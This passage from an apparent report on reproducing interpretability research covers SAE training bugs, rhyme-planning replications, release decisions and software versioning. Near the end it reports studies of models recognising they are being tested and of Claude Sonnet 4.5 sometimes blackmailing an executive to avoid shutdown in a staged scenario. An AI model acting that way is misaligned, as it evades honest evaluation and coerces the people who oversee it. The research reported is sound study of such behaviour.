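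A team at Google DeepMind ran into this. It replicated the method and, as Google DeepMind summarises, found that it did worse than resampling. The longer account in Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* goes into the reasons. When the team worked through the mathematics of the ghost term, it noticed that the fewer dead features there are, the harder the term pushes each one. A single dead feature in a wide dictionary gets an update orders of magnitude larger than it would if many were dead. Treating all features as dead at the start weakens the push on each one, which is probably why Anthropic's bug helped. Google DeepMind's correction was to multiply the ghost term by the fraction of features that are dead:

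$$L = L_{\text{SAE}} + \frac{n_{\text{dead}}}{n}\, L_{\text{ghost}}.$$

With this change ghost grads performed about as well as resampling, and treating every feature as dead at the start no longer helped.

The same team's training runs became unstable when supposedly dead features fired strongly, because the exponential of a large number is enormous. The team fixed this by using $e^{\min(x,0)}$. Bloom's mistake amounts to $e^{\max(x,0)}$, which differs by one word in the code but disables the method.

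It would be unfair to hold this against Anthropic, which asks readers to treat these notes like remarks from a colleague at a lab meeting and announced its bug within weeks. The episode also supports reimplementing methods independently. If everyone had copied Anthropic's code, they would have copied the bug too, the method would have looked fine, and fewer people would have had a reason to examine the formula. But the code would have immediately shown outsiders why their results differed, which they couldn't tell from the prose alone.

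In March Anthropic reported that several of its earlier training improvements no longer made a meaningful difference after further changes, including bug fixes. By April it used neither ghost grads nor resampling because fewer than 1% of its features were dead. Prose recipes still caused problems, though. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) corrects a later training recipe, which had given the range for the random starting weights as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the size of the model's activation vector. For $n = 512$, the misprint makes the starting weights about 23 times too small.

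### Does a language model plan its rhymes?

The SAE replication could at least use a model of the same general kind, since anyone can train a one-layer transformer. Rhyme planning is harder to check. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and studied how it completes the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The model might pick that word only when it reaches the end of the line, or pick it in advance and write the line to fit.

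Lindsey and colleagues argue that the model plans its rhymes in advance. Using a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 30 million features, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active on the newline character before the second line began. They then suppressed those features and injected one for "green" at each position in the prompt in turn. The final word changed only when they intervened at the newline. Across 25 other poems, injecting a planned word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. Both the model and the CLT are proprietary, so nobody outside Anthropic can rerun these experiments.

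Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested how far the result extends to open models. He splits it into three claims:

- the intervention works at one position and nowhere else;
- that position is the newline, well before the rhyme;
- features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

The first claim could be true of a model that improvises, because steering the model toward a word just before it has to produce that word will make the word more likely. Only the other two claims are evidence of planning.

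Jacopin used four open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and CLTs that other people had trained for them. He paired these with different rhymes to make seven test cases. In each, he gave the model a short poem that stopped just before its last word, suppressed the features for the natural rhyme, and boosted one feature for a different word. He did this at every position in the prompt and at eight strengths from 0.5 to 100, and recorded how probable the new word became.

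| Model | Features in the CLT | Rhyme | Best strength | Increase over baseline | Probability reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 | -out | 25 | 9,974,880× | 0.482 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 | -ee | 25 | 806,260× | 0.853 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16,000 per layer | -ation | 25 | 33,860× | 0.0091 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 1 | 157× | $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 5 | 16.4× | $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$ |
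| Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 10 | 5.4× | $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 2.5 | 3.8× | $8.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |

The first claim held in all seven cases, but the effective position was the last token of the prompt in six and the token before that in the seventh. There was no effect at the newlines. The first claim is also less informative than it looks, because randomly chosen features had their largest effect at the final token too, though that effect was far smaller. The new word became likely enough to change what the model writes in only the top two rows.

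A prompt that ends right before the rhyme arguably leaves the model nothing to plan, so Jacopin also stopped some prompts at the newline, intervened there, and let the model write the whole last line. In Gemma with the smaller CLT, the intervention clearly worked, but only on the next word. The injected word "around" began the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme didn't change. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out."

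### Settings the original leaves open

Lindsey and colleagues don't say how strongly they pushed the features, and Jacopin adds that they report no baseline probabilities and that their figures are interactive, not numeric. He had to search for a strength himself. The best value ranged from 1 to 25, and in one case the effect shrank with every increase above 1. Using 10 throughout would have understated the effect in most rows of the table.

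A steering strength doesn't carry over from one model to another either. Maar and colleagues (2026) shifted the rhyming of 23 models by adding a direction, computed without a CLT, to their activations. Jacopin repeated this on three of the models. In Llama 3.2 3B he got their headline result, with the share of rhyming lines falling from 60% to 30%, but Gemma 2 2B rhymed more often. The added direction was 29 times as long in Gemma as in Llama 3.2 1B (116.1 against 4.0), so the same multiplier changed the activations by a very different amount.

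The choice of feature mattered most. In the third row of the table, injecting the feature most closely tied to the whole rhyme group raised the probability of "myself", the word Jacopin was measuring, by a factor of 3.5. Injecting the feature closest to "myself" raised it by a factor of 33,860. With other features, choosing by rhyme group worked better. Even after the 33,860-fold increase, the probability of "myself" was below 1%, because it started at about 3 in 10 million. Jacopin therefore recommends reporting the absolute probability and the baseline.

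The scoring rule also nearly misled him. He had preregistered that a line would count as redirected if its last word rhymed with the injected one. By that rule, the intervention at the newline seemed to work slightly in Gemma, with 38 of 720 lines redirected, compared with 21 without it. But a line that starts and ends with "around" passes the test without any planning. When he excluded lines in which the injected word appeared before the end, the count fell to 4, compared with 20 without the intervention. He chose this stricter rule after seeing the data, and he reports six versions of the count so that readers can choose the one they think is fair.

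### What the null result means

The main limitation is that Jacopin used a different method to find his features. Lindsey and colleagues started from a completed poem and traced which features had led to the final word. Anthropic later released tools for this kind of tracing on open models, but Jacopin reports that none could handle these CLTs on consumer hardware. He instead searched for features whose output pushes the model towards a rhyming word. Such features are good at making the model say a word immediately, but the search might miss features that represent a word to be used later. In all seven cases, the features he suppressed weren't active at the final token, so he was pushing the model away from the natural rhyme rather than removing a plan.

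To reduce this problem, he checked every active feature at the newlines, not just those his search had found, and saw no concentration of rhyme-related ones. That check also relies on what the features output, so he ran a test on Gemma that needs no CLT. He took two poems that were identical except for the word ending the third line, copied the model's entire internal state at the newline from one to the other, and let it write the fourth line. The rhyme switched to the other poem's in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment could have detected a rate of about 1.4%.

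This makes it less likely that Jacopin had the wrong features, at least for Gemma. It doesn't fully rule out a plan, because the recipient poem's own rhyme word was still in the prompt. The model could have used that word as a backup, much as GPT-2 small's backup heads take over in IOI.

The other limitation is size, since Jacopin estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is two to three orders of magnitude larger than his models. He compares his result with *Latent planning emerges with scale* by Hanna and Ameisen (2026), which, in his summary, reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3 models with CLTs and found that the signs of it grow stronger from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Jacopin's largest Qwen3 model has 1.7 billion, near the bottom of that range, where the signs were weakest. So the two studies are compatible, and the simplest way to reconcile them is that small models improvise and larger ones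 plan, though neither settles what Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Ameisen also co-wrote the original study, so the positive replication is less independent than one by outside researchers, although it uses models that outsiders can run.

An earlier version of Jacopin's paper concluded that the small models improvise. After peer review he changed this to say that he had "not recovered" planning, which is the most his evidence supports. He had also made mistakes that a working reference implementation would probably have caught. His previous code read activations from the wrong point in the network and reported three rhyme features as active at the final token, but at the correct point all three were exactly zero. His program also measured the probability of "self" when he wanted "myself". Changing the software version moved one headline probability from 0.777 to 0.687 with identical weights.

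### Which causes of a mismatch code can rule out

When a reconstruction disagrees with the original, the original code would settle some of the possible explanations and leave others open.

| Possible cause | Would the code alone rule it out? | Are weights needed too? |
|---|---|---|
| Different model | No. The code runs, but on another network. | Yes, the model's, or remote access that allows interventions |
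| Different dictionary | No. Training code allows a similar dictionary, not the same one. | Yes, the dictionary's and the model's |
| Different feature selection | Partly. The code shows the selection rule, unless the authors picked features by hand. | Yes, to see which features the rule selects and what others would do |
| Different strength | Yes for the value used, if the code or its settings record it. | Yes, to test whether the result survives other values |
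| Different prompts | Yes, if the prompts come with the code. | No, except to test new prompts on the original model |
| Different metric | Yes. Anyone can run the scoring function on their own outputs. | No, though rescoring the original needs its saved outputs |
| Error in the original | Partly. A reader may spot a bug. | Usually, to measure how much the bug changed the published numbers |

Having the code for *Towards Monosemanticity* would have made its result much easier to reconstruct. The model is a small one-layer transformer, and Bricken and colleagues trained it on the Pile partly to make the work easier to reproduce. With the training scripts, an outsider could have built a close copy of the model and the dictionary, then changed one thing at a time until the 60% came down. The ghost grads bug was also in training code, so with that code other teams could have found it and measured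 its effect on open models without Anthropic's weights.

The code used on Claude 3.5 Haiku would have shown Jacopin the strength, the scoring rule and the method for choosing features, which were most of what he had to guess. He still could not have learned from it whether his models are too small or their CLTs too coarse, the explanations that matter most for his null result. A company that won't release a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku could still publish the probabilities behind its figures, including the baselines.

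### Hours and compute

None of these reconstructions needed much computing. Nanda trained each dictionary in about 12 hours on a single A6000, a workstation graphics card. Bloom puts the cost of a 20-hour run on the same card at about $10, so Nanda's runs would have cost roughly $6 each. After adopting Anthropic's advice and shrinking the dictionary, Bloom needed only three hours. Jacopin did everything on one consumer card. After a download of 17 to 41 gigabytes, searching a CLT for rhyme features took three to four minutes, and testing one strength at every position took seconds.

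None of them reports how many hours the reconstruction took, and that was surely the larger burden. Nanda mentions that his first few dictionaries failed because he had set the sparsity penalty too high, and that the original team advised him on how to mix the training data. Most outsiders don't get that help. Anthropic writes in its contribution statement that it is hard to convey how much work Bricken and Templeton put into trying out algorithms and settings. Without the code, a replicator has to repeat some of that work before comparing results.

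## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

The original code would have saved Nanda, Bloom and Jacopin time. A team can decide separately whether to publish its weights, code, data and tables.

Google DeepMind published the weights of Gemma Scope, its collection of SAEs for the open-weight Gemma 2 language models. Neel Nanda, who runs the team behind it, has explained that the team couldn't release the data and "didn't go to the effort" of releasing the code, so he doesn't count the work as true open source.

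With the published SAEs, anyone can run text through Gemma 2, see which features activate, and ablate them. Other teams have also built on the project; for example, the Gemma version of the circuit-tracing software in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) runs on Gemma Scope transcoders. But an outsider can't retrain an SAE or transcoder with one setting changed to test whether a feature reflects the model or the training procedure.

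### Ownership, rights and time

A company that sells access to a model has a reason to withhold the weights, since they are its product and it can't recall them once someone has downloaded them. A dictionary trained on such a model is nearly useless without the model. It also reveals the width of the model's activations, because each feature's vector has one number per dimension. These concerns don't apply to a team that trained a toy model for a paper.

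Code for a proprietary model may depend on the company's internal systems for loading the model and running it across many machines, so publishing a version outsiders can run may mean rewriting it. Two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme built the circuit-tracing library with two staff mentors, and a separate organisation, Decode Research, connected it to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. According to Neuronpedia, the bottlenecks in such collaborations are its own engineering time and the time it takes to verify an implementation with the researcher.

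Authors may also expect released code to bring years of questions and bug reports. Anthropic addresses this on the front page of *headvis*, a tool for viewing attention heads, by stating that nobody maintains the code and that the company doesn't commit to fixes. Unmaintained code is enough for checking a published figure.

Publishing data raises questions of rights that a research team often can't settle by itself. The text used to train a dictionary may belong to thousands of publishers, and other data is private. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for example, compares Claude's behaviour in tests with real conversations from users who had agreed to let the company train on them, but not to have strangers read them. Where an experiment allows it, authors can avoid the problem by writing their own prompts, as Wang and colleagues did with their IOI templates.

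Researchers may also withhold files because they fear being scooped. A doctoral student who has spent a year training dictionaries may have two more papers planned on them, and a larger team with the same files could finish first. Follow-up findings can come quickly. When Anthropic sent an outside researcher an advance draft of a 2026 paper, he and two junior colleagues had a preliminary new finding in time for *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*. They were on friendly terms with the original team, but a competitor could have been as fast. Checking the first paper requires only the files behind its figures, so the student can withhold the other dictionaries until the later papers are out.

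### The worry about capabilities

Some researchers want secrecy for safety reasons. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) ask whether interpretability findings could advance AI capabilities faster than they advance alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*, Chan recalls that one trigger was concern on Twitter about H3, a new network architecture that some people saw as a capabilities advance that came from interpretability.

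Hobbhahn and Chan think publication is good by default, because it lets more people build on the work and makes authors more careful, but they worry about exceptions. A finding might inspire better architectures. Two capabilities papers had already cited Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation, and their authors confirmed this. (An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.) A tool that detects whether a model has learned a concept could also help developers fine-tune models faster.

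They concede that by 2023 interpretability had produced very few capability gains. They don't find this reassuring, because they expect a tool's value for capabilities to grow with its value for safety, so the lack of gains may only mean that the tools were still poor. They also expect a few findings to have most of the impact. Five harmless publications would therefore be little evidence about the effects of a sixth that contained a real breakthrough, which could not be withdrawn once published.

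Others are more wary of publishing. Lucius, one of the researchers Hobbhahn and Chan asked for an opinion, thinks alignment requires enough understanding to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand, and he expects that level of insight to carry a high risk of massive capability improvements. Nate Soares would like a large interpretability community that shares results freely among its members but not with anyone else. His post *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* has the more modest aim of keeping people willing to discuss the tradeoff. In a reply to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, James Payor argues that developers use any new understanding to build a more complicated network, which leaves everyone as ignorant as before. He admires Anthropic's early work on transformer circuits but thinks publishing it was probably harmful.

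The simplest objection, also from the replies, is that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, so a published interpretability finding speeds up interpretability proportionally more than capabilities. Stephen Casper, another invited contributor, points out that most techniques for making networks interpretable make them worse at their tasks. He and Nanda think researchers should make the decision before starting a project, not at publication, because work that would do harm if published is mostly not worth starting.

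One reply quotes a writer called 1a3orn on the harm of keeping tools secret. A closed group might solve interpretability if all it took were one brilliant insight, but secrecy does much more harm if progress depends on good software, because software improves when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier in exchange for a world where everybody can look inside their models fairly easily.

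The evidence that interpretability research can improve models has grown somewhat since 2023. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the study of attention mechanisms with many fundamental improvements, although it counts informal analysis as interpretability. Anthropic's 2026 work on what it calls a global workspace also led to a new training technique, in which a model learns to state ethical principles when someone interrupts it and asks it to reflect. The model then behaved better even in conversations where nobody interrupted it. The technique was meant to improve safety, but it shows that a finding about a model's internals can lead directly to a new training method.

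Hobbhahn and Chan recommend sharing work with high potential to advance capabilities with a few trusted people first, and making the rest public. They rate foundational insights as the most dangerous, detection methods such as probes as less dangerous, and a paper that reports one more circuit as very low risk. By that ranking, most of the studies this report has described should be public.

Even when a finding is dangerous, Hobbhahn and Chan's argument is a reason to delay or withhold the whole paper. It gives little support to the common practice of publishing the paper and withholding the analysis code, since a developer who wants a better architecture can take the idea from the text. Withholding the code hinders that developer much less than it hinders a reader who wants to check the result. General-purpose tools are an exception, because a developer could use the software itself. Hobbhahn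 and Chan mention another exception that they consider less important. A company with access to a published test for deception could train its models to pass it, so researchers may want to hold some tests in reserve.

### Releasing the method on another model

Companies have often withheld their own models and released their methods for use on open ones. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, OpenAI trained its largest dictionary on GPT-4 but released code and dictionaries for open models. Anthropic has taken the same approach several times.

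*Circuit Tracing* introduced attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another as a model produces a particular output, and demonstrated them on an 18-layer language model. Lindsey and colleagues used the same approach to study the rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The library Anthropic released in May 2025 lets users draw these graphs for supported open models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Users can then change a feature's value and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

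Even the method was slightly different for Gemma at first, because it used the Gemma Scope transcoders instead of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). In August 2025, Lin (2025) announced open CLTs and code for training them in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. These accompanied a joint report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations, who replicated and extended the method.

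A user who draws a convincing graph for Gemma and confirms it by intervening has tested attribution graphs as a method. The result also indirectly supports the Claude study, because a method that works on several models is more likely to have worked on another. But it doesn't test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. The library is still useful when results disagree. Jacopin compared his own CLT code with it, and all 90 of the top-ranked features he checked matched, so a bug in this part of his program is unlikely to explain his null result.

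Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) have the same limitation. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One reads an activation and writes a description in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic ran NLAs on Claude, the descriptions suggested that Claude knew it was being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

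Anthropic released the training code for natural language autoencoders (NLAs), along with trained NLAs for several open models. Lin and Chanin (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that anyone can query the NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B through Neuronpedia. By default, a user gets 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens, for a maximum of 1,920 tokens an hour. That is enough for short prompts, but a 20,000-token transcript would take more than ten hours.

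Outsiders can use this to study the main weakness Anthropic reports: NLA descriptions sometimes contain invented claims. One description mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Readers can easily catch an error like this by checking the text, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. An outsider who measured how often Gemma's NLA produces invented claims still wouldn't know the rate for Claude's, and couldn't confirm the 26%. Anthropic could make that number partly checkable without releasing any weights by publishing the description behind each verdict on the public problems. Readers could then recount the verdicts and judge whether the descriptions really express suspicion of a test.

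### A reference implementation beside a large-model result

The 2026 paper on the global workspace did come with code. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues argue that Claude holds a small set of concepts in a form it can report and reason with. They find these with the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in an activation would change what the model says now or later. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, the lens for that layer is the matrix

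$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

an average over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the paper, gives the example prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" partway through the model, although the word isn't in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

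The companion repository, *jacobian-lens*, contains code to fit and apply the lens on open models, a walkthrough notebook, and prompt sets that Anthropic wrote and licensed for reuse. It doesn't include model weights or the text used for fitting. The code also shows how effects are combined across positions, which the equation leaves open. For each starting position, it adds up the effects on the current and later positions. This gives early positions more weight, because in a 128-token prompt the first position can affect 128 positions and the last can affect only one. Averaging the effects for each starting position instead would weight all starting positions equally.

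The missing text matters less than one might expect, because about 100 prompts are enough to make a usable lens, according to the repository. The invited reviewer and his colleagues used 25 prompts for Qwen 3.6 27B and reproduced several of the experiments. They worked from the draft paper and report that a coding agent given the paper did the job "pretty well", though they recommend checking its work. On a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, fitting a lens to four prompts took about an hour on eight H200s (high-end data-centre chips). So experts, at least, can rebuild a simple method without code if it comes with a detailed appendix, though the same people might have had far more trouble with a CLT.

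The repository probably helps beginners more. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, rewrote the method for an old Mac, using Anthropic's code as a reference. The new lens was worse than the logit lens, an older and simpler technique, at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. A numerical test showed that the program computed its derivatives correctly, so a bug there is unlikely to explain the failure. But the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the result has little bearing on Claude. It does show that the new lens isn't better on every model.

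Finished lenses for specific open models are also available in the collection *Jacobian Lens*. A commenter on the invited review used the one for Qwen 2.5 7B to detect when the model was silently following a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple word-frequency baseline scored 0.690, a smaller lead than the commenter had required in advance. Anyone with the lens can run tests like this, including ones the original researchers never thought of.

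Outsiders still cannot check the claims that matter most for safety. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down, but it sometimes did when Anthropic suppressed internal patterns such as those for "fake" and "fictional". The reviewer suspects that part of this effect may come from steering the model away from certain words, which then changes the rest of its response. An outsider could test that explanation only by intervening on Sonnet 4.5 itself.

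### Remote access

Outsiders could run such a test without having the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US academic project, hosts large open-weight models on shared machines. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop and sends it to NDIF, which runs it inside the model and returns the results. For open models, the main benefit is that the researcher doesn't need to own expensive hardware.

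A company could offer the same service for a closed model, and outsiders could then suppress Claude's "rabbit" features at the newline or repeat the blackmail experiment with different words suppressed. The company would have to pay for the computing and protect the model, since enough activations could help a competitor copy it. It could reduce that risk by vetting users, capping requests and allowing only the kinds of intervention the paper describes. Ordinary chatbot access is no substitute because users can see the model's answers but can't change its activations.

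### What to release, artifact by artifact

Authors can nearly always release the analysis code and the data behind the figures, even when they can't release the model. Whether to release other material depends more on who owns it and what it would cost to share.

| Artifact | Cost of release | Usual reason for withholding | Check lost without it | What to do if it can't be public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
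| Model weights | Small for a research model; for a commercial model, control of the product | Revenue, security, misuse | Any new experiment on the model the claim is about | Offer remote access that allows interventions. Release the method on an open model, and label it a test of the method. |
| Trained dictionaries | Storage and a format others can load | They need a closed model, or the authors plan more papers | Whether the reported features fire and act as described | Publish activation examples and measured effects for every reported feature. Hold back only dictionaries the paper doesn't use. |
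| Training code | Removing or rewriting parts tied to internal systems | Proprietary infrastructure, lack of time | Whether the result survives another seed or setting | Publish all settings, seeds and software versions, and a small version that runs on an open model. |
| Analysis code | Usually modest, with no duty to maintain it | Lack of time, fear of being scooped | Which ablation, average or tie-breaking rule produced the numbers | Remove the calls to internal systems and publish the rest, including the scoring functions. |
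| Prompts and training text | Checking copyright and consent | Licences, privacy | Whether the result depends on particular examples | Name the public dataset and the exact rows used, or repeat the test on prompts the authors wrote. |
| Data behind the figures | Very small | Often just oversight; sometimes private text in the examples | Recomputing averages, finding outliers, comparing with the baseline | Remove the private text and keep the scores for each example. |

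## Preparing a release from which every figure can be regenerated

A team that has decided to publish its analysis code still has to make it run and produce the same figures on other people's computers. Most of this work is easier during the project than afterwards, because by the time the paper comes out, the team may have upgraded its software and forgotten which settings it used.

### One figure and the files behind it

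Suppose a paper includes a heat map of how much each attention head in GPT-2 small matters for IOI. It has 12 rows for the layers and 12 columns for the heads. Each cell's colour shows how much the logit difference changes when the experimenter patches that head.

The grid uses 100 IOI sentences, each paired with a three-name sentence. The names in an IOI sentence, including the answer that completes it, come in the order ABBA or BABA, where A is the right answer and B is the repeated name. For example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" is a BABA sentence. In the usual pairing, described by Miller and colleagues, the partner sentence fills the same template with three names drawn independently of the first sentence. The two sentences line up token by token as long as every name is a single token and the place and object stay the same.

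Then run each IOI sentence $x_i$ again, overwriting the output $z_{\ell,h}$ of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ with that head's output on the partner sentence $x'_i$. The value in the cell is the average change:

$$E_{\ell,h} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\Big[L\big(M(x_i)\text{ with } z_{\ell,h}\text{ taken from } x'_i\big) - L\big(M(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

That takes 14,400 patched runs and 200 ordinary ones. A strongly negative cell marks a head that helps the model predict the right name. Releasing this figure requires the following files (the names are suggestions).

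| File | Contents | What happens to the heat map without it |
|---|---|---|
| `uv.lock` | Exact version of every software package | The code may crash, or new defaults may change the values without warning. |
| `config.json` | Model name and revision, loading options, numerical precision, hardware | A reader may load the model differently. Small effects can vanish in rounding error. |
| `prompts.csv` | All 100 pairs as text and as token numbers | A fresh random draw shifts every cell slightly, and pale cells can change sign. |
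| `make_prompts.py` | Templates, name lists, seed | The map stays the same, but nobody can draw new sentences in the same way. |
| `run_patching.py` | The patching and the scoring | The reader has to guess the six ablation choices, and the pattern itself may change. |
| `effects.csv` | The logit difference for every sentence and head, with and without patching | Checking a single cell means running the model again. |
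| `plot_heatmap.py` | The averaging and the colour scale | The same numbers can look stronger or weaker. |
| `README` | The commands in order, the running time, the expected result | The map stays the same, but the reader has to work out how to produce it. |

### Freeze the software

A lock file lists the exact version of every package the code uses, including packages that other packages depend on. Tools such as uv write one automatically. Authors often list only the libraries they import themselves, which isn't enough. SAELens, a popular library for training and analysing SAEs, depends directly on 14 other packages, and DepScope's *sae-lens*, a page in a third-party package index, shows TransformerLens among them. A reader who installs the right version of SAELens can therefore still get the wrong version of TransformerLens.

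TransformerLens, a library written by Neel Nanda, lets researchers save and overwrite activations while a model runs. In 2023, its installation command fetched the library from GitHub without specifying a version. A notebook that begins with that command installs whatever code is in the repository on the day someone runs it.

The tools change quickly. According to piwheels' *sae-lens*, SAELens went through six major versions between April 2024 and July 2025, and its developers released four versions on 24 November 2024. TransformerLens has had fewer major versions, but each one can break old code. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer announced the removal of HookedSAE, a recent addition for working with SAEs, and directed its users to SAELens.

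The largest change came in April 2026, when TransformerLens introduced a new loader, TransformerBridge. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) explains that earlier versions contained their own implementation of every supported model, and any difference from the Hugging Face original could cause a bug. Hugging Face is the company whose website and software most researchers use to share open models. TransformerBridge runs the Hugging Face implementation and attaches TransformerLens's tools to it. Dumas's *nnterp* takes a similar approach with a package built on nnsight, another library for changing a model's internals. In both cases, Hugging Face's transformers library computes the activations, so the lock file has to fix its version too.

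| Tool | What researchers use it for | Latest listed version |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Saving and patching activations | 3.1.0 (April 2026) |
| nnsight | The same, on any PyTorch model, locally or through NDIF | 0.8.4 (November 2026) |
| SAELens | Training and analysing SAEs | 6.43.0 (May 2026) |
| transformers | Loading and running Hugging Face models | 5.22.0 (October 2026) |
| circuit-tracer | Drawing and testing attribution graphs | Record the Git commit |

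These numbers come from DepScope's *transformer-lens* and SAELens pages, the nnsight page on PyPI (the main index of Python packages), and Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes*. TransformerLens and SAELens have probably had newer releases since the spring. For circuit-tracer, a commit hash is more precise than any version number because it identifies one exact state of the repository.

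Larson has kept most old notebooks running for now. HookedTransformer, the class that older notebooks use to load a model, still works in version 3, and so do the old names for activations. But he intends to remove the class in the next major version and may remove the old names too. He has already dropped four loading options, including one that loaded only a model's first few layers.

Some library changes make old code produce a wrong number without raising an error. Hugging Face's older GPT-2 code returned a layer's output as a tuple, and researchers wrote `[0]` to get the array out of it. In nnsight, the output is now a plain array whose first dimension runs over the prompts, so `[0]` selects the first prompt. An old line meant to set a layer's output to zero for all 100 prompts would now do so for only the first, and the average effect would be about a hundredth of its correct size.

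The Circuits articles, published online by Distill in 2020 and 2021, were an early model in interpretability for releasing code with each figure. They describe neurons and circuits in an image classifier and link to notebooks that readers could run in a browser through Google Colab. The notebooks rely on Lucid, a visualisation library written for TensorFlow 1, which Colab stopped supporting in 2022. A reader today would probably have to recreate the old environment or port the code. The articles are still readable, and TransformerLens links to the first of them, *Zoom In*, from its front page.

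### Name the model and how the code loads it

A release should identify its model by the full Hugging Face name, such as `openai-community/gpt2` rather than "GPT-2 small", and by the commit hash of the repository that holds the weights. The weights of a model as old as GPT-2 are unlikely to change, but the developers of a newer model may replace its weights or tokenizer under the same name. Hugging Face's loading function accepts a commit hash, and TransformerBridge accepts an already loaded model, so authors can load a specific version with the first and pass it to the second.

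Two loaders can give different activations from the same weights. The old TransformerLens loader rewrote a model's weights to make its internals easier to analyse. The rewriting doesn't affect the model's predictions, apart from rounding, because each change cancels out later in the computation.

The first step concerns layer normalisation. Before each attention layer and each MLP, GPT-2 rescales the incoming activation to have mean zero and standard deviation one. Call the result $\hat{x}$. The model multiplies it by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$, and the next component then applies its own weights $W$ and bias $b$. Since

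$$W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta) + b = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,\hat{x} + (W\beta + b),$$

the library can fold $\gamma$ and $\beta$ into the next component's weights and bias. That component computes exactly what it did before, but the activation just after the normalisation is now $\hat{x}$ instead of $\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta$.

Centring works in a similar way. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of its input, so the library can subtract the mean from everything a component writes without affecting later components. The library also centres the final weights, which shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount. If the logits of "Mary" and "John" are 15 and 11 and the average over the vocabulary is 10, they become 5 and 1. The logit difference is still 4, and the probabilities of all the words are unchanged, but a figure showing only the logit of "Mary" could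 look quite different.

The step that matters most for the heat map moves a constant out of each head. A head's output is a weighted average of vectors from earlier positions, with weights that sum to one, so a constant added to every vector is also added to the average. The library can therefore remove the constant from the head and add it to the layer's output afterwards. For example, if a head's output is a single number that includes a constant of 4, the library can subtract 4 from the head's output and add 4 to the layer's.

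| | Original weights | Processed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Head's output on the IOI sentence | 5 | 1 |
| Head's output on the three-name sentence | 3 | −1 |
| Change when the experimenter patches the head | −2 | −2 |
| Change when the experimenter sets it to zero | −5 | −1 |

Patching gives the same result in both versions because the constant cancels, but zero ablation does not. A team that made the heat map by zero ablation could see it change after switching loaders, even with the same model, prompts and scoring function. Combining files from the two versions also gives wrong results. If a reader patches the saved value of −1 from the processed model into the original one, the output changes by −6 instead of −2.

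This mistake is now easy to make because the old loader applied all these steps by default, while TransformerBridge applies none of them unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, according to the TransformerLens migration guide. Authors should record the loader and its settings in the configuration file and alongside any saved activations.

The equalities above are mathematically exact, but computers round at every step, so processed and unprocessed models still differ slightly. The effect is larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks according to a score. A rounding difference can change which sub-network gets the token, and the outputs then diverge. For Mixtral, one such model, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the error in the logits, measured against the default model at half precision, has a standard deviation of about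 0.002. It suggests skipping the weight processing to reduce this error. An error that small hardly affects a logit difference of 3.56, but it can change the order of heads whose effects are nearly equal.

### Save the prompts themselves

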